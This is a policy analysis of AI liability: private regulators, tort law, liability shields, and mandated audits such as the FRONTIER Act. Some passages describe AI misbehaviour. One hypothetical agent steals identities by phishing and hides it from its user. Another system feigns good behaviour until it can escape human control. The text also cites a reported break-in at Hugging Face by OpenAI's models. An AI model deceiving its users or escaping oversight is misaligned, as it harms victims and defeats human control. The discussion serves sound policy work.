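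Negligence law would not make the seller liable for all that harm, even if it was foreseeable. A plaintiff would also have to show that the seller failed to take a reasonable precaution and that this failure caused the injury. The seller might be liable for selling to someone who had just announced a plan to poison the village, but not for selling to an apparently peaceful customer who turned violent ten years later. Ball acknowledges that a developer who met the standard of care would not be liable.

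Still, Ball can answer that nobody yet knows what precautions are reasonable for a model that can help with almost anything. After an attack, a lawyer can nearly always find a filter that would have stopped it, and jurors who know the attack happened may think the developer should have installed that filter. If almost every harm is foreseeable, the case depends on whether the developer was careful enough, which is the least settled question. So this part of Ball's argument depends on his doubts about juries.

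Ball says that judges and jurors with no special knowledge of AI would set the first real safety standards, in whatever order accidents brought cases to them. Most suits settle or are dismissed, so few produce a precedent, and juries sometimes award very different sums for similar injuries. He fears that one bad ruling could set American developers back by much more than a month while they compete with China.

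Courts can use expert witnesses and appeals to cope with technical subjects. But a ruling can have a wide effect even if it binds no other court. *Garcia*, for example, influenced how later plaintiffs framed their claims. There is less evidence so far for Ball's fear of a sudden halt. The interruptions he described in *What Should Be Done*, a June 2026 essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, came from the White House. The administration had revoked public access to Anthropic's model Fable, and OpenAI had apparently limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of companies at the government's request.

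Plaintiffs' lawyers prefer defendants who can pay. Ball gives the example of Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese startup built on models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If a business deployed Manus in a way that hurt someone, he argues, Anthropic would be by far the easiest target, however little it had contributed to the harm. The victim would still have to prove that Anthropic itself was careless, but defending a lawsuit is expensive, and a company with a good defense may settle anyway. A certificate that ended such suits early would save the developer that money, even when the developer was at fault.

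Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, where the developer can't monitor its use and users can remove its safeguards. A plaintiff can therefore always name a precaution that a closed model would have had. Ball concludes that any liability regime would in practice hold open-weight developers strictly liable.

Ball's claim probably goes too far. A jury in a negligence case can weigh the benefits of releasing a model openly, including the gains for research and competition that Ball mentions. A developer whose tests showed that the model added little to what criminals could already do would also have a decent defense. The claim is more plausible for a very capable model, when keeping the weights private may be the only effective precaution. But a private regulator would have the same difficulty, since it would have to decide whether a developer can publish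 such a model and still be taking heightened care. Ball suggests separate standards for open models but doesn't say what they would require.

Others who have studied the question share Ball's doubts about relying on lawsuits alone. Ramakrishnan (2026), a legal scholar who has worked with Ball on regulating AI companies, calls liability on its own "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse" for governing the most advanced AI. An essay in Lawfare gives tort law an "important, albeit subsidiary" role and tentatively favors administrative regulation if only one is possible. Both support oversight before harm occurs, but a legislature could adopt that half of the exchange without protecting developers from lawsuits.

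### Why Ball prefers private regulators to an agency

Ball expects a single federal AI agency to attract lobbying from every profession that AI threatens, including lawyers, teachers and the health care industry. Each could ask, in the name of safety, for rules that protect its income. He also doubts that Congress would fund the agency adequately. He cites the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls on AI chips but lacks the money and computer systems to do it well, even though both parties often support the controls.

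Private regulators could raise money from philanthropists and adopt new technology faster, including AI systems that test and monitor other AI systems. They could also pass safety information between developers, who risk an antitrust investigation if they share it directly. Competition would push them to lower their costs and improve their methods, and some could specialize, for instance in robotics or models for biology.

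Ball presents each developer's choice between private regulation and tort law as a market test of which system is better. But the people most at risk from misuse are third parties with no say in that choice. Developers might choose private regulators because the regulators prevent accidents cheaply, or because victims can no longer sue. Ball also suggests that lawmakers could later judge private regulators by the injuries and property damage linked to the companies they oversee. That would be a better test, but it would take years to produce useful numbers, and rare disasters might never show up in them.

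The exchange also depends on developers caring about lawsuits. Anton Leicht, who agrees with Ball's overall vision, argues in *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'* that a company may not worry much about damages it might owe years later if it believes it is close to building AI that could transform the economy. Such a company could decline to take part.

### Fathom's and Hadfield's support for a legal reward

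Fathom puts more weight than Ball on what businesses and customers gain from certainty. According to MeriTalk, Freedman has said that people widely agree on the need for guardrails but have little faith that government alone could provide them, and that uncertainty over who is responsible when AI goes wrong is becoming an obstacle to innovation. He told Axios that certification is a way to bring risk below the industry standard, though it would not eliminate it.

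Fathom's Lauren Wilson argued for Ohio's HB 628 at the March 2026 hearing. In Citizen Portal's *Fathom director Lauren Wilson urges voluntary independent verification for AI* (2026), an AI-written summary of the hearing, Wilson described certification as a "green check" that tells buyers a product has met a heightened standard. Schools and health care providers might prefer certified vendors, and the legal presumption would give companies another reason to join. Wilson thought the system would be most useful where AI could cause physical harm, as in some health care applications or construction equipment, and called it one of several tools.

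Wilson also compared private regulators to Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical goods and other products. The comparison supports the case for private testing more than the case for legal protection. Manufacturers pay for the Underwriters Laboratories mark because retailers and customers look for it, even though the mark does not stop an injured customer from suing.

According to the Ohio House of Representatives, Hadfield testified in favor of HB 628 at the same hearing, as did representatives of the Ohio Chamber of Commerce and the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group. Ball names Hadfield's work on regulatory markets as one of his main inspirations. In Hadfield's version, developers must buy oversight from a licensed private regulator, as the law professor Gabriel Weil explains in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026). HB 628 doesn't require developers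 to take part, so it needs a legal reward to encourage them. By supporting the bill, Hadfield accepted this voluntary approach as at least a useful step.

The exchange also appeals to some people wary of regulation. The Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* welcomed the original SB 813 as a voluntary system that would give developers predictability and protect them from frivolous lawsuits. But it warned that private bodies can acquire coercive powers over time. It cited the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which grew out of voluntary associations and now oversees stockbrokers. In 2024 a federal appeals court limited the authority's power to expel a firm without government review.

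### Supporters' interests and how their positions have changed

On the title page of his proposal, Ball lists his Fathom fellowship and says the views are his own. OpenAI hired him in June 2026 to lead a new policy team, according to *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer* (Dina, 2026). By November he was its Head of Strategic Futures, the title he used in *The Silent Consensus* (2026). He made the proposal 14 months before joining, so the job can't explain it. But OpenAI is a defendant in the Florida State University suits and now has a large stake in whether developers get liability protection.

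Fathom says it relies on philanthropists and takes no donations from corporations, including AI developers. But it might have its own institutional interest. A nonprofit with Fathom's funding would apparently have passed the independence test in SB 813's 2025 text, so Fathom might have been able to apply to become one of the private regulators it was asking the state to create.

Ball's statements about how much liability protection developers would get have varied. According to *How Big Tech is trying to shut down California’s AI rules*, an article on the California State Senate's website, he told a reporter that the "lowest-hanging fruit" for the industry would be a federal standard that shields developers from most legal liability. That sounds broader than protection from misuse claims, though he was describing what companies could agree on. In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*,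 another essay in his newsletter, he conceded that people who want liability to create a "race to the top" on safety "have a point".

Ball's June 2026 plan would make it a federal requirement for leading developers to publish safety frameworks, according to SmarterX, which produces a podcast about AI. Private auditors would check each company against its own safety plans, and the government would certify the auditors, much as it licenses accountants. In 2025, Ball wanted private regulators to write their own standards. SmarterX's account mentions no liability shield. Ball may still favor one, but he now seems to put less weight on a voluntary bargain.

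Fathom has moved further. In 2026, its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* still told companies that certification would bring "legal clarity". But in July, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, Fathom welcomed the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would require independent audits of large developers. It called the bill the most complete federal framework yet and asked for stronger government powers to make companies fix problems early, but did not ask for liability protection for developers. Neither did Freedman and Hadfield in their August commentary, which argued that independent audits would help insurers price the risks of advanced AI and that voluntary disclosure was not enough.

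Fathom still supports voluntary systems, and it applauded a pilot program that Connecticut's legislature passed in 2026. But its recent positions suggest that it values legal protection mainly as a way to get developers to join when the law can't make them. If Congress made audits compulsory, that reason for the protection would largely disappear. Ball's reason would remain, because he thinks developers should not be liable for most misuse in the first place.

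## The case for keeping tort liability whole

Many critics of the exchange like the idea of outside experts examining AI systems. In their April 2025 analysis of SB 813, staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee called this a strong policy aim and suggested that the reward for certification could simply be the trust of customers and government buyers. They objected to the immunity, as did plaintiffs' lawyers and consumer groups, who wanted courts to keep applying ordinary negligence law. The law professor Gabriel Weil thinks ordinary negligence law is too weak for the most dangerous systems.

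### A floor or a ceiling

Suppose a private regulator requires the home-repair app to answer 500 test questions about wiring, roofs and ladders, and nobody thinks to include gas. If the standard is only a minimum, a company that passes must still consider gas, because a family hurt in an explosion can sue it for not testing for such an obvious danger. If passing blocks such lawsuits, the company can ignore gas until the private regulator notices the gap.

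The committee's staff thought SB 813 would set a ceiling on safety efforts, because developers would need to do only enough to get certified and stay certified. They contrasted it with SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. That bill would have set a floor, which many people thought too high, by requiring developers of powerful models to adopt safeguards against critical harms. The staff argued that no certification process can foresee every risk of a complex system used in open-ended settings. They wanted companies to keep looking for new dangers, and thought immunity would remove the financial reason to do so.

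In one of the staff's examples, a developer gets driving software certified and sells it to a company with a fleet of cars. The fleet company notices serious safety problems but puts the cars on public streets anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The family can't recover from either company, because neither meant to kill anyone. The private regulator may lose its license, but that doesn't compensate the family. The staff also noted that deployers would be safer in court if they never examined a certified product, since nobody could then show that they had caused harm intentionally.

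The staff's other example is a certified companion chatbot that encourages users to kill themselves. California legislators were then considering SB 243, a bill (since enacted) that sets safety rules for such chatbots and lets injured people sue. The staff thought SB 813 would restrict a bereaved family's claim despite that right, so certification by a private body could have removed a remedy that the legislature had just created.

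A certified developer would have somewhat more to fear than the staff suggested. A developer that ignored complaints about gas could lose its certificate, and with it the defense against suits over later injuries. But the private regulator would first have to find out about the complaints, and a developer might hesitate to report a problem that could lead it to lose the certificate.

Ramakrishnan expects the threat of liability to make developers less willing to investigate and disclose new, poorly understood risks. An engineer's memo about a model's strange behavior, for example, could be shown to a jury. Negligence law partly offsets this problem for familiar dangers such as gas, because a jury can find a company careless for failing to test. Ramakrishnan's objection is strongest for dangers that nobody in the industry tests for yet, where negligence law doesn't provide that incentive.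 Immunity would reduce the legal risk that such a memo poses to the company, but it would also keep juries from examining why the company hadn't run a test.

The staff's remaining objection was that immunity makes injured people absorb losses they did nothing to cause. A reader named Cullen made a fuller version of this argument in the comments on Hyperdimensional, Ball's newsletter. Cullen argued that when a careless developer injures a bystander, one of them has to bear the loss, and leaving it with the bystander is also a policy choice. The developer, in Cullen's view, is more to blame and could more easily have prevented the injury. Ball answered that contracts can deal with some kinds of harm to third parties and that the other kinds are probably rare. Weil pointed out that a developer and a stranger have no contract with each other.

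### What a certificate can already do in court

The Consumer Attorneys of California argued that courts can take private regulators' standards into account without a liability shield. A company can already tell a jury that it followed them. If the standards are good, a court can use them to decide what reasonable care requires, and the company will usually win. But the attorneys wrote that injured people should not lose their rights because of inadequate standards. On this view, a shield changes the result only when the standards were inadequate, and it then protects the company at the expense of the people it injured.

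But a shield would also change the result when the standards were good and a jury got the case wrong, which is what Ball fears. It would spare a careful company the cost of a trial, too. Under SB 813's original defense, it would also have changed the result when a company had stopped following good standards, as the home-repair company did when it skipped its safety questions.

The attorneys' argument depends partly on how often juries hold companies liable even though they met a good standard, compared with how often standards have gaps or companies fail to follow them. Nobody can estimate either rate for AI yet, because states have barely begun to set up the licensing systems.

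An advocacy coalition of the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy (CITED), the Children's Advocacy Institute and TechEquity wrote that a developer under pressure from competitors could recklessly cut corners in training a system, rush it to market, and still be protected by its certificate. They gave the hypothetical example of an armed AI drone that accidentally brings down a passenger plane. The developer would owe the victims' families nothing, even if the attorney general had already moved against the private regulator's license and the regulator had begun to decertify the developer.

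The groups also doubted that the attorney general could control the private regulators. The bill appeared to require the attorney general to license at least one applicant, even if none was good enough. The groups thought the grounds for revoking a license were too narrow, because they covered only "material" inaccuracies, systematic failures and "significant" harms. They preferred that lawmakers simply require developers to accept regulation, as makers of other dangerous products must.

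Ball's version addresses the complaint about recklessness because reckless developers would lose the safe harbor. But victims of misuse would still bear losses that a developer's ordinary carelessness made possible.

### Why Weil thinks ordinary liability is too weak

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) replied to the Lawfare essay that gave tort law a subsidiary role. His central claim is that liability directly addresses the main problem, which is that developers profit from taking risks that fall partly on other people.

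Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, argues that tort liability can work even while experts disagree about how dangerous AI is. A regulator must decide in advance how strict to be, and may end up too strict or too lenient. A company facing liability pays according to the harm its systems turn out to cause, so it will pay little if they are as safe as it believes.

Negligence law examines only some of the choices that lead to an injury. When a driver hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the danger or whether the driver should have bought a lighter car. Weil expects courts to treat AI similarly, asking whether a developer used well-established safety techniques but not whether it should have built such a system at all when nobody fully knows how to control it. A victim would then lose a negligence case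 if no known technique would have prevented the injury.

Weil would therefore make developers of the most advanced models strictly liable, as the law already does for people who blast with dynamite or keep tigers. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, has published a one-page case for a model bill based on the same principle. One reason it gives is that victims can rarely prove carelessness, because the evidence about how an AI model was designed, trained and tested is inside a few companies.

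Rhode Island's SB 358, which Weil helped design, is narrower. Suppose a user asks an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent steals people's identities with phishing emails and hides this from the user. The bill would make the developer liable if a human who did the same would be liable, and if neither the user nor anyone who had adapted the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it. In *Liability for AI Harms*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution recorded in mid-2025, Weil said that the bill deliberately created no new liability for misuse and was unlikely to advance that year.

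Strict liability has drawbacks too. Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, warns in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (2026) that it could greatly raise the cost of insuring against injury and so hurt the people it is meant to protect. Ball worries about how far such claims could reach. He cites a 2025 California bill that would have let people sue fossil fuel companies over the Los Angeles wildfires, on the theory that climate change from burning fuel caused the fires. Weil's rule would not go that far, because the plaintiff would still have to show that the AI system itself did something wrongful.

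### Harm too large to pay for

Even strict liability deters too little when the damage could exceed everything a company owns. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes of this kind, where compensation would not be feasible.

Suppose a developer worth $500 billion is about to release a model with a flaw that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected harm (probability times damage) is $1 billion. But the developer can't lose more than $500 billion, so its expected liability is only $50 million. A $200 million fix would therefore be well worthwhile for society, but the developer would expect to save money by skipping it.

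Weil proposes that courts charge developers for the risk of a disaster when a smaller accident happens. Suppose the same flaw has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a minor accident that could easily have become the disaster. If the court adds $95 billion in punitive damages to the victim's compensation, the developer's expected liability rises by $950 million to the full $1 billion, and the repair is worth paying for.

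In an essay in Noema, Weil describes a near miss in which a misaligned system, one that pursues goals its makers didn't intend, reveals this by doing limited harm. Its makers will probably reprogram it or shut it down. A system that better understood its situation might have behaved well until it had a chance to escape human control. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models may be a real example of a near miss. Ordinary damages would cover what the intrusion cost Hugging Face. The punitive damages Weil proposes would depend on how much worse the harm could have been, and on how closely the risk of that worse harm was connected to the risk of the harm that occurred.

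Immunity would remove the suits in which a court could award such damages. Ball's misuse-only safe harbor would leave some of them, because developers would stay liable when their systems went wrong on their own. But unless the developer had been at least grossly negligent, it would block suits over a user's small, clumsy attack that showed how easily someone could carry out a large one. Ball's option of reserving full protection for smaller incidents has the same drawback. If Weil is right, legislators should be especially careful to preserve the smaller suits, because the damages can still be collected in them.

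The remedy would require a large change in the law. Weil's 2024 post *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* acknowledges that current law greatly limits punitive damages. The Supreme Court has said that awards of ten or more times the victim's compensation will rarely be constitutional, and has barred juries from punishing a defendant for injuries to people outside the case. If the minor accident in the example did $10 million in damage, the punitive award would be 9,500 times the compensation. Even if a legislature passed Weil's rule, the courts could strike down the awards.

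This use of punitive damages also depends on near misses happening. If the flaw in the example had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a minor accident, the punitive award would have to be $950 billion, more than the developer is worth. If a dangerous system caused no minor accidents, there would be no case to bring before a catastrophe. Weil concedes in an essay for the Institute for Law & AI that liability handles such risks badly. He also concedes that it can't address the harm a leading company does by pushing its rivals to race less carefully.

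Developers might even learn to prevent small accidents without making disaster less likely, for instance by training a model not to do anything that looks alarming. Weil acknowledged this danger in comments under the 2024 post. He wants awards to be much larger when preventing that kind of accident would also reduce the risk of disaster.

Weil favors liability partly because it doesn't require agreement about how dangerous AI is. But to calculate near-miss damages, a jury would have to estimate the chance and size of a disaster that never happened. Experts who disagree about those numbers before a legislature would also disagree in court. His case against immunity for ordinary injuries doesn't have this difficulty, because the jury only has to value harm that has already occurred.

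### Settlements and legal costs

Supporters of the exchange can reply that the critics compare private regulators with an idealized court system. They can point to Ball's complaints that few suits set a precedent and that much of the money goes to costs. Citing empirical research, Ball also doubts that liability makes companies much more careful.

The point about settlements is a stronger argument about guidance than about deterrence. A company that expects to pay a large settlement has a reason to prevent the accident, even if no judge writes an opinion. But other developers learn little from a settlement, like the one in *Garcia*, about which precautions would have been enough. A private regulator's published standards could provide that guidance without blocking anyone's lawsuit.

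Weil admits that courts may also be too slow. A company takes precautions because it expects to be liable, and judges can't announce a rule until a case reaches them. If AI advances quickly, developers could make the most important decisions before the first serious cases are over. Weil thinks this is a reason for legislatures to set the liability rule in advance, while Ball thinks it is a reason to rely on private regulators.

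Legal costs also affect deterrence and compensation differently. A developer has the same reason to be careful whether its money goes to the victim or to the victim's lawyer, but the victim receives less when the lawyer takes a share. Cullen answered Ball that the costs usually hurt the injured person more than the company, and that the sensible response is to make litigation cheaper. Another option is a no-fault fund, which pays victims quickly without deciding who was to blame. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) recommends studying how to combine such a fund with liability and with protection for audited companies.

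### Narrower protection

Several of the objections apply less to a weaker shield. The presumption of reasonable care that replaced SB 813's immunity protected only developers, so the pedestrian's family could have sued the fleet company as usual. The chatbot user's family and the families of the plane's passengers could have removed the presumption with evidence that the developer was careless. The committee's staff had asked for something close to this, with clear standards for responsible companies and continued liability for failing to take proper care. But such a weak presumption may not attract many developers. More of the objections would apply to Ohio's stronger presumption, because proof of ordinary carelessness does not defeat it.

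Weil would limit whose claims the protection blocks. He told The Cognitive Revolution that SB 813 as introduced was "net negative", mainly because people who had never chosen a certified product would lose the right to sue over it. He finds it fairly unobjectionable for users to give up that right, because they can choose a product whose certifier they trust, and a private regulator that certified bad products would lose their trust. In Hyperdimensional's *Putting Private Governance into Action*, Ball calls the exchange "all upside" for developers, who may join or leave as they like, but a pedestrian injured by a certified product would not have had that choice.

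Weil's example is a self-driving car that must sometimes choose between a small risk to its passengers and a larger one to other people on the road. Most buyers would prefer a car that protects them. A private regulator competing for developers' business would have little reason to insist on protecting pedestrians, and under SB 813's original text an injured pedestrian couldn't sue the developer.

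The state could license only strict private regulators, but Weil doubts that this would leave them much to do. If officials can measure safety well, they can enforce a standard directly, and if nobody can measure it, officials can't tell which private regulators are good. The arrangement makes sense only if officials can't judge AI systems but can judge the organizations that do, and Weil sees no strong evidence of this. He may underrate how likely this is, because checking a regulator's staff, finances and methods is easier than testing a model.

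Weil said he might support a liability shield that covers only users' claims, combined with strict liability for developers that refuse certification. In the home-repair case, this compromise would let the teenager burned by the wired gate sue but not the homeowner who fell off the ladder, whereas Ball's rule would let the homeowner sue but usually not the teenager.

Consumer groups would probably reject that as well. Users or their families filed many of the pending suits against chatbot makers, and a 14-year-old can't be expected to compare private regulators. Weil sees the number of such claims as an advantage, since protection from them might be enough to persuade developers to join.

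By July 2026, Weil was proposing that states require developers to carry liability insurance instead of relying on licensed private regulators. An insurer loses its own money if it misjudges a developer's safety, while a private regulator may lose only its license. The required coverage would grow with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities, according to a talk announcement from Harvard College (2026).

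Insurers could refuse to cover a developer until it took certain precautions, or charge it less for taking them. They would have little reason to do either if courts could not make the developer pay damages. Weil and Arnold (2025) made this point to a state panel on AI policy in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, warning that insurance without liability probably won't make companies bear the costs of the harm they cause. A legislature that wanted insurers to inspect AI developers would therefore have to be careful about how much liability it removed.

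## The case for mandatory oversight with ordinary liability

A restaurant has to let health inspectors into its kitchen, and a customer who gets food poisoning can still sue it. The city doesn't offer the owner protection from lawsuits in return, because the owner can't refuse the inspection. Some people want to treat AI developers the same way. If the law makes oversight compulsory, legislators don't need to offer developers liability protection to get them to cooperate, and injured people keep their right to sue.

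### Oversight that companies must buy

The private regulators in SB 813 and Ohio's HB 628 derive from a model in which oversight was mandatory for companies. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) proposed that model when Jack Clark worked at OpenAI, before he helped found Anthropic.

In this model, a government decides what results it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. It then licenses several private regulators, each with its own way of getting those results. One might collect data from the cars and use machine learning to spot dangerous driving. Every company that makes self-driving cars must hire one of these regulators, but it can choose which one and switch later. The regulators compete on cost and efficiency but aren't supposed to compete on safety, because each must meet the government's target to keep its license.

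Clark and Hadfield thought governments could not match the industry's money or expertise. In 2017 Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent $16.5 billion on research and development, while the budget of the US National Science Foundation was about $6 billion. If companies had to buy regulation from private regulators, investors and engineers would have a reason to work on it. Officials could then oversee five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies.

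Something similar already exists for lawyers in England and Wales. Under a 2007 law, a government-appointed board approves the bodies that regulate lawyers. Anyone who wants to do certain legal work, such as representing clients in the higher courts, needs a license from one of those bodies.

Companies in Clark and Hadfield's model "would not have the option of remaining unregulated". Ball's plan and the state bills kept the competing private regulators but dropped the requirement that companies hire one. Without that requirement, private regulators needed another way to get customers, which liability protection was meant to provide.

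*What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, by Hadfield and Freedman, argues that only government can set minimum requirements that bind everyone. But it also presents the presumption in Ohio's HB 628 as one reason developers would hire private regulators in the near term. The paper calls this a presumption of reasonable care, which makes it sound milder than it is, since proof of ordinary carelessness doesn't defeat it. The other rewards the paper mentions, cheaper insurance and access to government contracts, would not weaken injured people's legal claims.

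Clark and Hadfield suggested that their model might start with voluntary efforts by industry, so Hadfield can consistently support an opt-in system as a first stage. But replacing the duty to hire a private regulator with a reward for doing so lets a careless developer opt out if the regulator would demand expensive changes. It also weakens the regulator's position, because an unhappy developer can leave the system altogether. If hiring a regulator were mandatory, the developer could only switch to a competing regulator that has to meet the same target.

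### Anthropic's plan and the Illinois audit bill

In 2024 Anthropic expected that the law would eventually require outside testing of AI models, but thought nobody yet knew what standards to test them against. By June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted binding rules. Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI exponential* compares advanced AI models to airplanes, which regulators can keep on the ground. In July 2026, staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted the essay at length in their analysis of SB 813. Amodei would require a qualified third party to test every model above a certain amount of computing power for four dangers:

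- cyberattacks
- biological weapons
- loss of human control
- automated research that could speed up the other three

The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

Anthropic published a policy framework alongside the essay. It would require developers of advanced AI to start regularly hiring at least one independent evaluator, with no financial interest in them, within six months of the law's enactment. The evaluator would see the developer's full risk report, use its most capable models, and publish a review stating any disagreement with the developer's conclusions. Evaluators could get money from the government or a shared fund so that they don't depend on the companies they review. These terms would not protect developers from lawsuits or limit state tort claims. The mandate would also bind Anthropic's competitors, which may be part of its appeal to the company.

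In May 2026, Illinois legislators passed SB 315, which applies to developers of large AI models with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each developer must publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and must hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance. The auditor gets all the material it reasonably needs and reports any significant departures from the law's requirements. The state attorney general and emergency management agency can read the report, and the public gets a summary.

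The California staff's account of SB 315 mentions neither liability protection in return for the audit nor anything that would displace tort claims. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, although OpenAI had earlier backed another Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would have shielded developers from some lawsuits. Governor JB Pritzker had signaled that he would sign SB 315. Illinois bills become law unless the governor vetoes them within 60 days of receiving them, so SB 315 is almost certainly law now.

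### The federal bills

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have required large developers to publish plans for handling catastrophic risks, and every developer of the most advanced models to report serious safety incidents to a federal center, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The center would also have licensed private regulators, and each large developer would have had to hire one to check twice a year whether it was obeying the law and whether its safety plans were good enough.

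A bipartisan draft of federal AI legislation would have blocked some state AI laws for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A federal law that overrides state law can also bar tort claims if its wording is broad enough, because courts sometimes treat a damages award as a requirement imposed by the state.

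In July, Obernolte and Trahan turned the draft's oversight provisions into a separate bill with more specific wording on state law. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers, and developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below it. Revenue and spending are measured over the previous 36 months.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
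| Frontier developer | Has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report with each new frontier model; report serious safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risks; hire an auditor every year to check compliance with it |
| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development | Hire a licensed private regulator to judge whether its safeguards are adequate, with a report at least every six months |

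The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must also involve the model helping someone make a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without real human oversight, or escaping control.

The auditors and private regulators would therefore have no reason to look at the home-repair app's advice about light switches. A lawsuit would be the main check on that kind of harm, whereas SB 813 and HB 628 would have let private regulators examine it. Supporters of the exchange can fairly say that the federal mandate leaves most everyday injuries without expert oversight, but legislators could write a broader mandate. In July 2026 California was considering two bills, AB 2023 and SB 1119, that would require yearly independent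 audits of companion chatbots.

#### What the private regulator would judge

Under the FRONTIER Act, a very large developer's safeguards are adequate if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This differs from the test in a negligence case. Suppose a model is expected to produce $500 billion in benefits but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster, which amounts to $10 billion in expected harm. A $1 billion safeguard would halve that risk. The developer could argue that it meets the federal standard without the safeguard, because the benefits are 50 times the expected harm. In a negligence case, the court would ask why the developer didn't spend $1 billion to prevent $5 billion in expected harm.

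Negligence law has the opposite gap. Weil complains that courts ask whether a developer took the usual precautions but not whether it should have built the system at all. The federal test comes close to covering that second question. If Congress kept both the test and negligence liability, a developer could not rely on a model's large benefits to excuse a missing safeguard, or on ordinary precautions to excuse a model that was too dangerous to release.

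Ordinary liability could also make up for weak enforcement. When a private regulator recommends a fix, the developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or plans to do. It can be fined up to $1 million a day for failing to answer, but the listed penalties don't cover a developer that answers honestly and then does nothing. Regulations might add a duty to act. Otherwise the government's main power is to suspend a model once a catastrophic risk is imminent, so Fathom wants it to have stronger powers that it can use earlier.

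If a developer ignored a private regulator's recommendation and a disaster followed, the victims' lawyers could try to use the regulator's report against it before a jury. The bill has no clause that keeps such reports out of court. This risk gives developers a reason to make the recommended repairs, though it may also lead them to press private regulators to put less in writing.

#### Whose liability would change

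The FRONTIER Act gives developers no protection from lawsuits. It does stop states from imposing new obligations on them for disclosures about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. The sponsors aimed this clause at laws such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

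States could still enforce general laws that don't single out AI developers, including negligence law. The bill has no clause on tort claims, so a developer might argue that a verdict against it for skipping an outside test imposes a new obligation in an area the bill bars states from regulating. The exception for general laws should usually defeat that argument. A state law making only AI developers strictly liable wouldn't qualify for the exception, but it would probably survive because it doesn't concern disclosures, audits or incident reports. Ohio's HB 628 would probably survive too, since it doesn't require developers to do anything. A state could therefore offer liability protection on top of the federal duty.

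The bill does protect the private regulators. If a model they assessed causes a catastrophe, victims could sue them only for death or serious physical injury caused by willful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence. The June draft also shielded them, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. A small organization could not pay for a billion-dollar disaster, and few organizations might take the job without some protection.

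But Clark and Hadfield had warned about this kind of arrangement. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies gave high ratings to mortgage securities that turned out to be nearly worthless. US regulators had relied on the agencies' ratings for decades while exempting them from some lawsuits and supervising them very little. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would at least have to revoke a private regulator's license if a model lacked adequate safeguards, unless the private regulator had found the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make.

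Obernolte and Trahan introduced the bill on July 23, 2026. It was still in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. Even the AI bills that committees had approved had not reached the House floor by that month, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. OpenAI supports the bill's audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. But the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce the bill.

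### Whether anyone can write the standard

A company can't comply with a mandate unless it knows what counts as passing. In a letter about AB 1405, a California bill on AI auditors, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other trade groups called the AI auditing profession "virtually non-existent". They said it lacked standard procedures, rules of professional conduct and the resources for complicated audits.

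California's experience gives this objection some support. Early versions of SB 53, on advanced AI, and SB 243, on companion chatbots, required independent audits, but the enacted versions did not. Staff of the Assembly privacy committee concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of a system for deciding who may audit and by what standards. Newsom has since signed AB 1405 along with SB 813. AB 1405 requires a state registry of AI auditors by 2029 and will bar unregistered people from performing the audits it covers, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

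Supporters of a mandate answer that Congress doesn't have to write technical standards. King, in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, praises the bill for licensing private regulators to judge each developer's safety plan, so that their methods can change with the technology. Clark and Hadfield likewise would have the government set the goal and private regulators find ways to reach it.

Judging private regulators by their results works well for self-driving cars, because officials can count crashes and see which regulator's customers have too many. It works less well for catastrophes, because a private regulator could approve dangerous models for years without any of them causing a disaster. Two competent regulators could also disagree widely about whether a model's benefits outweigh its risks. An official in the Commerce Department would have to decide which of them deserved a license,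 and Ball expects a central AI regulator to attract heavy lobbying.

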